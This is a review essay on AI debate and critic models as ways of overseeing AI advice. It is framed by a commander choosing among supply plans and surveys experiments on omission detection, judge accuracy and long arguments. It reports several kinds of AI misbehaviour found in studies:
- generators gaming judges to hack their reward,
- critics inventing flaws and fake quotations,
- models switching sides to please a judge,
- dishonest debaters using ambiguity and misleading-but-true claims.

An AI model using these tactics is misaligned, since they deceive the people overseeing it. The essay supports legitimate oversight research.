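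Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate developed and considered more solutions to a business problem than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on an expert, and that they chose a better one. Groups that communicated by computer also considered more solutions than groups that met face to face, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

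A likely explanation is that when a critic attacks a plan without offering an alternative, people have to think of one themselves, whereas a counterplan encourages them to choose between the two. If so, the new options came from the listeners rather than the advocate. A commander who hears why the road convoy will probably fail, and has an hour to think, might come up with the corridor even if no adviser mentioned it, provided the commander knows enough to invent a plan.

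In Schwenk's earlier experiment, however, participants who received no planning help came up with more alternatives within particular areas of the business, such as marketing or production, than those who had read the devil's advocate's critique. The critique seems to have drawn attention to the company's overall strategy and away from smaller changes. Criticism of the road convoy could similarly make a commander think about convoys in general and overlook a simple change of route.

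Counting alternatives also doesn't show whether the best feasible one was among them. To measure that, an experimenter would need to know the full set in advance, as with the six plans for the town, leave some off the list and record how often an advocate names a missing one. None of these experiments did this.

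## Whether an AI critic can find what is missing

AI researchers have come closer to that test, although they used lists of words and medical notes instead of plans. They left something out of a set they knew in full and recorded whether an AI model noticed. Their results bear on the second of the five premises, that the opposing advocate can find the better option.

### An omission leaves nothing to criticise

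Suppose Adviser Two reviews Adviser One's list of the road convoy, the night convoy and waiting. If one of the three can't work, Adviser Two can discover this by checking them one at a time, because an unworkable plan is on the list *L* even though it is outside the feasible set *F*. The corridor is in *F* but missing from *L*, so Adviser Two can't find it by rereading the list more carefully. Adviser Two has to think of plans that nobody has written down and then check each one, which is the same work as drafting a list from scratch.

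*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in AI models that write answer keys. In one test, a model received 15 words and a rule, such as "the word must contain a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fitted. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing words, the smallest model scored 0.60 at judging and 0.26 at listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. The 15 words included every correct answer, so this task was much easier than thinking of a negotiated corridor.

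Chen and colleagues also planted errors in finished lists and had models review the lists. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones, but they also reported errors in lists that had none. After subtracting those false alarms, the detection rate was about 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance.

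These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason, the gap between how well it judged answers and how well it listed them fell from 0.26 to 0.01. This worked because a short rule defined the right answers. Reasoning helped much less reliably when models had to write tests for computer programs, where they had no such rule. There is also no short rule that defines every way of getting supplies into a besieged town.

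A review can even leave a list less complete than before. Chen and colleagues point out that when reviewers mostly strike out wrong items, a larger share of the remaining errors are omissions.

### Early critics and incomplete summaries

An older experiment was more encouraging. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text. People who saw up to eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Most of the model's critiques were about something a summary had left out. In one example from the data, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

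Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose, either a false statement or an important omission. People with the model's help found 45% of these flaws, compared with 27% for people without it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted people valid, and 73% of those from unassisted people, so the extra critiques weren't just noise.

The critic had a big advantage, though, because it could read the source text. When Saunders and colleagues asked people to highlight the evidence for their critiques, a complaint about missing content had to point to a passage in the source. Adviser Two has no text that mentions the corridor. Every summary leaves something out, so complaints about missing content are also easy to make. A critic can make many of them and still overlook the omission that matters.

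Saunders and colleagues also found that models could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and they saw no sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. Adviser Two might similarly rate Adviser One's list as poor without naming a better plan.

### Missing facts in medical notes

Later researchers measured how often models notice an omission, which is a harder test than counting complaints. *AbsenceBench* (2025) asked models what had been deleted from a copy of a document, and they did badly even with the original beside it. They did much better when the experimenters put a placeholder at each gap. Nobody can do that for a commander without already knowing what is missing.

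Models have improved a lot since then, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in a practical setting. Some doctors use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. The checkers rated the flawed note lower 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission (chance is 50%).

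Rewording the instructions, taking votes and automatically optimising the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector. Changing the task helped. The model first listed the facts that the transcript established, then checked the note for each one. One version of this procedure caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes. Another caught 24.6% and raised false alarms on 2.7%. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from requiring a separate verdict on each.

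This weakness may be specific to AI. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing such notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. A human staff officer may therefore review an AI-written list better than a second AI system would, at least if the officer knows the subject as well as those doctors knew theirs.

The listing procedure depends on the transcript to establish what should be in the note. The commander's closest substitute for a transcript is a general list of things to try, such as the Army guide's list of tasks and forms of maneuver. That list would not lead a model or a human staff to consider negotiation.

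### When a critic improves the verdict

A critic that finds a flaw still has to get the judge to act on it. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models, in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems. They scored the judge by averaging how well it recognised right answers and how well it recognised wrong ones. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

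The critic helped only in the three of five critic-judge pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one of the other two pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, because it had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With so few pairs, and both conditions present or absent together in each, the experiment can't show which matters more. A commander could measure both beforehand by giving the critic and the staff old plans whose results are known.

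Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases in the pairs where the critic helped. On programming problems, a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit as a critic, because it added advocacy but no independent check. For a commander short of time, one careful objection may help about as much as a full exchange.

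Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked whether it is worth making the critic better at winning. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), it generated 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and had a weaker model score every combination. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's confidence in answer *a* after reading critique *c*, the ideal version of the game picks the answer that survives its most damaging critique:

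$$\max_{a} \min_{c} J(a,c)$$

On some tasks, when the judge had no critic, picking the answers it rated highest led to less accurate answers. This is judge hacking, in which answers win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking and generally made the chosen answers more accurate. But picking the most damaging of several critiques was barely better than using an ordinary one. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment considers the result for critics inconclusive.

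The "min" is taken only over critiques *c* that the model has generated, which limits its use for finding omitted options. If none of the 50 critiques mentions talks with the enemy, selecting the strongest one can't reveal the corridor as an option.

Both experiments also asked only whether an answer was correct, not whether a better one existed.

### Training the critic and its opponent together

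Selecting from 50 critiques is a weak substitute for training, which can teach a critic to make arguments it would never have made before. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model on difficult competition mathematics, both as a generator that wrote solutions and as a critic that attacked them. A smaller model, which stayed unchanged during training, judged whether the final answer was right.

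The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the generator, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. During this debate training, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress. They compared the debate with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
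|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between an imperfect judge and perfect marking:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training continued. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and accuracy fell while the generator's reward kept rising. The generator had learned to write comments that imitated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This matters most when nobody knows the right answers, because the trainers then can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should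 stop.

Showing the judge two competing solutions without a critic did not work. The generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The two-round holiday argument may have the same weakness, since it relies on the judge to rank two named options. Naming the corridor alongside the road convoy may not be enough unless somebody examines both.

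Critics also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a cap, the critic mainly pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped and quibbled over the wording of the problem. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward led it to object anyway. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations. In that case, letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, so later argument can be useful in training even if it adds little to a single verdict.

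Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a more worrying result. The generator also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious attacks and judge hacking got worse. One important difference is that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its easier problems. When most solutions are right, a critic rewarded only for rejections probably has little choice but to invent flaws.

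In their blog post on the research, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training. Users see only the generator's first answer, and the critic's job was to make that answer robust. A commander who listens to the critic directly doesn't have this protection. An invented flaw in the corridor plan could lose the commander 40 points, as Adviser One's silence did.

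In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, critics that did not learn alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than no critic, but Arcadia Alignment found an ordinary critic sufficient. A likely reason for the difference is that Arcadia Alignment only selected among answers, while long training gives the generator time to learn to beat a fixed critic.

A critic could be trained to find a missing option, but it would have to be rewarded for naming a better plan, and the judge would have to value that plan accurately. Kenton and colleagues found that even on mathematics, a critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise the correct verdict itself.

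### Two copies with the same blind spot

Kenton and colleagues used the same model as generator and critic, as Irving and colleagues had suggested. If that model tends to overlook negotiation, the generator and critic both will, and the second-best adviser's best option will be no better than those on Adviser One's list.

Suppose each adviser has a chance *p* of overlooking the corridor, and the correlation between their oversights is *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always overlook it together. The chance that both do so is

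$$P(\text{both overlook it}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each adviser has a 50% chance of missing the corridor, two independent advisers both miss it 25% of the time. This rises to 30% if their misses have a correlation of 0.2, and to 44% if the correlation is 0.77, which is hardly better than having one adviser.

The 0.77 is the average correlation between two models' errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation was this high even though the three models came from different companies. For human forecasters, it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The 44% only illustrates how much a shared weakness could matter, because making a forecasting error is different from overlooking a plan.

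Other kinds of question show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially accurate models and models that share characteristics. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Choosing the two best models could therefore give a commander two advisers with unusually similar blind spots.

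The models might also leave out the corridor because they favor another option. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side four models took on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, asking repeatedly and in different words. The models then debated one another with a weaker model as judge. They were more persuasive when arguing for their original side. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant.

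If both copies think the road convoy is the better option, the copy told to argue for the corridor may therefore write an impressive case and still lose. Another explanation is that the judge happened to share the debaters' beliefs. It chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whoever was arguing, which suggests that its own opinion strongly influenced its decisions.

Carro and colleagues also let the debaters choose a side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer. In a free-answer debate before a commander known to like convoys, both advisers might pick a convoy even if both had thought of the corridor. Letting them choose their own answers would then have no advantage.

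### Different models, different files and separate drafts

The obvious remedy is to use different models, though coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models will make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly by taking several answers from each of two models, looking at every pairing in which at least one answer is wrong, and counting how often both are wrong in the same way. A commander's staff could do this with old planning problems and choose the pair of models whose errors overlap least. According to the paper's title, an estimate of how differently two models produce their answers also predicts this overlap.

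Combining many models can help if every different suggestion is kept rather than put to a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote would discard a corridor that only one adviser had suggested, while a list of every different suggestion would keep it. The commander would still have to recognise its value among many others, and a model would first have to think of it without being given answers to choose from.

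Giving the advisers different information makes sense because two identical models can draft different plans if only one has read the liaison officer's notes. But the experiments described here didn't test this remedy on missing options, and it conflicts with the earlier advice to give both advisers the same files. The commander could get some of the benefit of each approach by giving the advisers different files while they draft, then giving both of them all the files before they argue.

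Separate drafting has better support. Elasky and colleagues found that errors on their logic puzzles came mostly from inheriting the proposer's framing of the problem. An adviser that writes its own list before reading Adviser One's can avoid this. Comparing the lists also makes omissions visible, much as the list of facts did for the medical notes. If only Adviser Two's list includes talks, the commander can ask why.

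However, a second draft by the same model may add little. Chen and colleagues tried a related repair on their answer keys by having a model propose further candidates and check each one, but the results were no better than its first attempt. Fox and colleagues' best procedure still missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions, although every missing fact was in the transcript. Separate drafting takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway, preferably with a model whose past mistakes differ from Adviser One's, and with a human officer writing a third list if there is time.

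## How well judges decide after an AI debate

If the second advocate finds the corridor and argues for it against the road convoy, the commander still has to recognise that the corridor is better, which is the third of the five premises. Researchers have often tested a simpler version of this. They give a judge a question with two possible answers, let one or two advocates argue, and count how often the judge picks the correct answer.

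### Stories that the judge could not read

In the earliest experiments, reported in two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues found that neither single-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. According to Kenton and colleagues, reading the human-written arguments did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with skilled debaters, many from New York University's debate team, and with debates that ran until the judge chose to stop. Each question was about a science fiction story of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for a randomly assigned answer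 that was wrong half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters and both human and AI judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer.

| Source | Advocates | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
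| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate had no advantage in the second row, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When GPT-4 worked alone as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

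In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, just as Adviser Two can produce the report showing that the enemy's air defences have left. But in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had not made good use of the evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A commander could avoid the second mistake by always waiting for one more reply.

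Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and select the one a judge would probably find most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. With consultants, more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate. This suggests that a very persuasive Adviser One is more dangerous alone than when it faces an equally persuasive rival.

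### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In those experiments, debaters may have helped mainly by passing on parts of a story that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested this with AI judges on nine sets of questions. For some questions, only the debaters could read the accompanying article, while for others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge had all the information the debaters had.

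When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest of them. But judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so a commander who has time to read the intelligence reports should do so.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than when answering alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The weakest judge did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Cutting the debates from three turns to one made no significant difference.

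The corridor decision resembles both kinds of question. If Adviser Two has read a liaison officer's notes that the commander hasn't seen, the debate can supply a missing fact, and there is fairly good evidence that this helps. Once both sides have laid out the facts, the commander still has to weigh a negotiation against a convoy, and the evidence that debate helps with that is much weaker.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

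An officer who has run convoys for 20 years will have opinions about convoys, whereas few people have any about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. To study judges with strong views, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges said whether specific claims about the disease were true, heard from and questioned one or two AI advisers that cited sources, and then answered again.

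Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised the sceptical judges' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. For the sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

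The overall figure for consultancy combines two large effects that nearly cancel out. The next table splits the consultancies by whether the judge and the consultant started on the right side.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

When a single adviser argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded about half of the judges who disagreed with it to abandon the correct one. This was less common when an opposing adviser argued the other side. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies, where they heard one adviser, and in 8.6% of debates.

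Firmly held mistakes were harder to correct. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 61.5% of debates changed their minds when they had little confidence in it, but only 33.3% did when they were strongly confident, which was no better than consultancy. So if the commander is already sure that convoys are the only serious option, a debate about the corridor may well fail even if Adviser Two makes a good case.

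Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges knew how reliable their own verdicts were. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard a single adviser. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancies.

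### Judges who know little about the subject

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges with weaker opinions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, one true and one false. In one pair, the United States in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for research into them and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

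The experiment collected 507 human judgments across several arrangements, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The debates probably helped, but the size of the gain calls for caution because the people who saw debates happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more mistakes to correct than the people who saw consultancies. These judges were also still far from reliable. Their final accuracy was modest, and another group, who read a debate and then answered a related question on the same topic, scored 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing.

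When Carro and colleagues counted only the verdicts in which judges were at least 85% confident after the debate, accuracy rose to 75%, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that standard. A commander could treat low confidence after a debate as a reason to ask for more evidence, if the town can wait.

AI judges were less consistent. Carro and colleagues showed the debates to eight models, first without assigning them a belief about the topic. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the judges what to believe beforehand, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each gained 7 to 10 points from debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

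Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of the larger models had probably been trained on these facts already, so debate could add little. That would fit the results of Khan and colleagues, whose AI judges had no information about the stories and gained a great deal from debate. AI judges also did well in Rahman and colleagues' study, where models told to imitate particular people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. A commander who wants an AI system to judge the debate should therefore test that model first, ideally on old planning problems that were not in its training data.

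### Several judges instead of one

A commander usually has a staff, and combining several judgments can cancel out individual mistakes. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 61\%$$

of the time, where *p* is 0.576. The same arithmetic works against a group whose members are usually wrong. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. Voting therefore works best after a debate has moved most judges above 50%.

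The human results roughly follow this pattern. Carro and colleagues grouped the individual verdicts and counted them as votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best final result of any arrangement with human judges. Since these figures reuse the individual verdicts, they are not independent evidence that debate works.

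Discussion did not make judges more accurate. In a separate arrangement, small groups read a debate and then discussed it with a neutral coordinator. Their members were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If the commander wants the staff's opinion of the corridor, it seems better to have each officer write down a verdict and a confidence level separately than to hold a meeting.

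A panel of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges was no more accurate than a panel of three, and requiring three to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-member panels of identical models, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge with the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for an unfamiliar plan that only one judge supports at first.

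Panels that mixed different models did better, with discussion raising the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different demographic profiles, so the improvement may have come from the profiles instead of the models.

### How much a rival adds to an adviser who is usually right

Most of the favourable results compare debate with a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who believed everything the consultant said would be right only 50% of the time, however knowledgeable the consultant was. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

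Michael and colleagues chose this comparison as a worst case, in which people can't tell when an AI system is misleading them. But an ordinary AI adviser picks the answer it rates best and is often right. Letting the consultant choose its answer makes it harder for debate to do better, because a judge can then do well just by agreeing with the consultant.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with 192 people. Each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI adviser was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the adviser, but half first read arguments it had written for both answers.

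People who had read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who had not, a difference that could be chance. Always following the adviser would have given 75%. The adviser did influence people less when they had read the arguments. They typically raised the odds they gave its answer about threefold, compared with about fivefold for people who had not read them. People who had read the arguments were also significantly more accurate on the questions that the adviser got wrong.

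Independent research did not remove the adviser's influence either. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each question online after reading the AI's answer. They became more confident in its answers even when those answers were wrong. Giving some of them an AI-written list of points to check did not help. Those who received the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. A staff officer who sets out to verify Adviser One's recommendation might similarly end up more convinced of it.

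Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison with AI judges. Their consultants chose the right answer on 71 to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges found them equally convincing whether they had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, as people were in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. But they also rejected right choices somewhat more often, which Recchia and colleagues did not find. Overall, debate gave no consistent advantage, and on the questions with a hidden article, judges were less accurate after a debate than after hearing the consultant alone.

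Whether a rival is worth having therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the adviser is right, *g* the accuracy that a rival adds when the adviser is wrong, and *l* the accuracy it takes away when the adviser is right. The rival improves accuracy overall if

$$(1-q)\,g > q\,l \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

For example, a rival that adds 30 percentage points when the adviser is wrong and subtracts 5 when the adviser is right is worth having if the adviser is right less than about 86% of the time. But an adviser's general record can be a poor guide to *q*. Adviser One might answer 95% of the commander's questions correctly and still be wrong about supply plans whenever the best plan isn't a convoy. The commander should also consider how much each mistake would harm the town, since one disastrous plan can outweigh many small improvements.

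Elasky and colleagues used the harder comparison, so their results are more encouraging than a win over a randomly assigned consultant would be. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and its rate of rejecting correct ones changed little.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judges' accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI system says. Because current models are usually truthful, a weak judge would score very well under OpenTrust, although nobody would be supervising anything. They propose measuring how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

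$$\text{score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for it. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

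In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, where the advocates could use a calculator and the judge could not, debate did best on this measure. Consultancy did worse than having the judge decide alone, apparently because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared only true and false answers to set questions, but the same measure would suit omitted options well. A researcher could test how much more Adviser One gains by proposing the corridor than by proposing the road convoy, with and without a rival.

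### Two answers, one of them right

Michael, Khan, Rahman, Recchia and Carro, with their colleagues, all gave judges two answers and made sure that one was right. This was a deliberate choice in at least one research programme. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which describes joint work with New York University, lists a debate between two players on a question with two choices among the programme's defining features. The format makes judges easy to mark, but it also removes the problem of omitted options. In the notation used for the commander's list, the best feasible option is always in *L*, so

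$$\max_{x \in L} v(x) = \max_{x \in F} v(x)$$

and the judge can lose value only by choosing badly from the list.

The reading-comprehension questions originally had four answers. Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one. They could instead have removed the right answer to test whether either debater would tell the judge that a better one was missing.

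Something like this happened by accident in the debates run by Michael and colleagues. After each debate, the researchers asked the debaters to rate how correct the official answer was. About 2% of the ratings were "definitely incorrect", and another 10% were halfway between correct and incorrect. But judges had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as right, so a debater would have gained nothing by pointing out that neither answer was good. These cases therefore can't show what a debater would do if naming a missing answer could win the debate.

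None of these experiments both let the two opponents add their own answers and rewarded them for adding a better one. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues left for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely. Elasky and colleagues let one side write its own answer, as did Kenton and colleagues in their later training experiment, but neither required the critic to offer a rival.

Most of this research also used questions with factual answers. The best plan depends partly on what the commander values, such as how many trucks the town's survival is worth, and facts alone can't settle that. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a 2025 study, used more similar questions, including moral dilemmas and contested issues, but it could not measure accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers. It found that judges favoured whichever side spoke second when debaters took turns. Kenton and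 colleagues found no significant effect of turn-taking on factual questions, but having both advisers submit each argument at the same time would be an easy precaution.

We can roughly estimate how much the missing test matters. Suppose the commander picks the better of two listed plans as often as Rahman and colleagues' judges picked the right answer. With only convoys and waiting on the list, the best result is 40. If somebody adds the corridor, a commander who chooses it over the road convoy 63% of the time averages about 65, a gain of about 25 points. If a debate raises that rate to 70%, the average rises to 68, a further gain of about 3.

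That assumes the rebuttal to the corridor is short. Khan and colleagues limited a whole debate to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues' debates were even shorter, but Adviser One could respond with a risk assessment hundreds of pages long.

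## Arguments too long for the judge to check

A debater could use a reply hundreds of pages long to persuade the commander to reject the corridor, even after the commander had recognised its value. The fourth of the five premises is that the commander still recognises that value after a long counter-argument. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from debates about physics between people, which a team at OpenAI ran to learn how a dishonest debater would try to win.

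### Physics debates and the tactics they exposed

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debates they ran in late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two debaters argued before a judge who knew less physics than either. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

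The early debates, in which the two sides exchanged short messages, did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then looked for tactics that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules to block each one, and tried again. It gave up statistical comparisons to do this faster, so its results show which tactics exist but not how often they succeed.

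One tactic of dishonest debaters was to pretend not to understand a question, or to reply with a new one, until the judge lost track of which objections were still unanswered. Under the new rules, each side made a few short claims and objected to the other's. The next round dealt with a single disputed claim, and this continued until the dispute was narrow enough for the judge to settle, with the winner of the last round winning the debate.

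Short claims are often ambiguous, though, and dishonest debaters took advantage of that. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone or the ice and the air, whichever was easier to defend at the time. Adviser One could similarly tell the commander that there is no agreement with the enemy. This is true even if nobody has asked for one, but it counts against the corridor only if the enemy has refused.

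To fix this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved just after the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the meaning that best suits its case. If several copies give different answers, the debater can show the judge the contradiction. This is easy with software, but human debaters could only approximate it, for example by replaying part of the debate.

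### When every claim is true but the whole misleads

Misleading implication, in which every claim is true but together the claims suggest the wrong answer, is the tactic closest to one-sided presentation. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often did this by breaking a problem down in the wrong way. Debating one claim at a time makes the tactic more effective, because the honest side has to pick a claim to contest and none of them is false.

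For example, Adviser One might claim that the road is open, the trucks are ready, the road convoy would deliver more than the night convoy, and waiting would deliver nothing. Adviser Two loses if it contests any of these claims. The mistake is to conclude from them that the commander should order the road convoy.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a remedy called meta-debate. Each round includes the extra question of which answer is better, given everything the two sides have said in that round. The honest side can continue the debate on that question. Adviser Two could then accept all four of Adviser One's claims and argue that they compare the road convoy only with worse plans, while a corridor would be worth twice as much. It could also accept everything Adviser One said about the airlift and add that the enemy's air defences have left.

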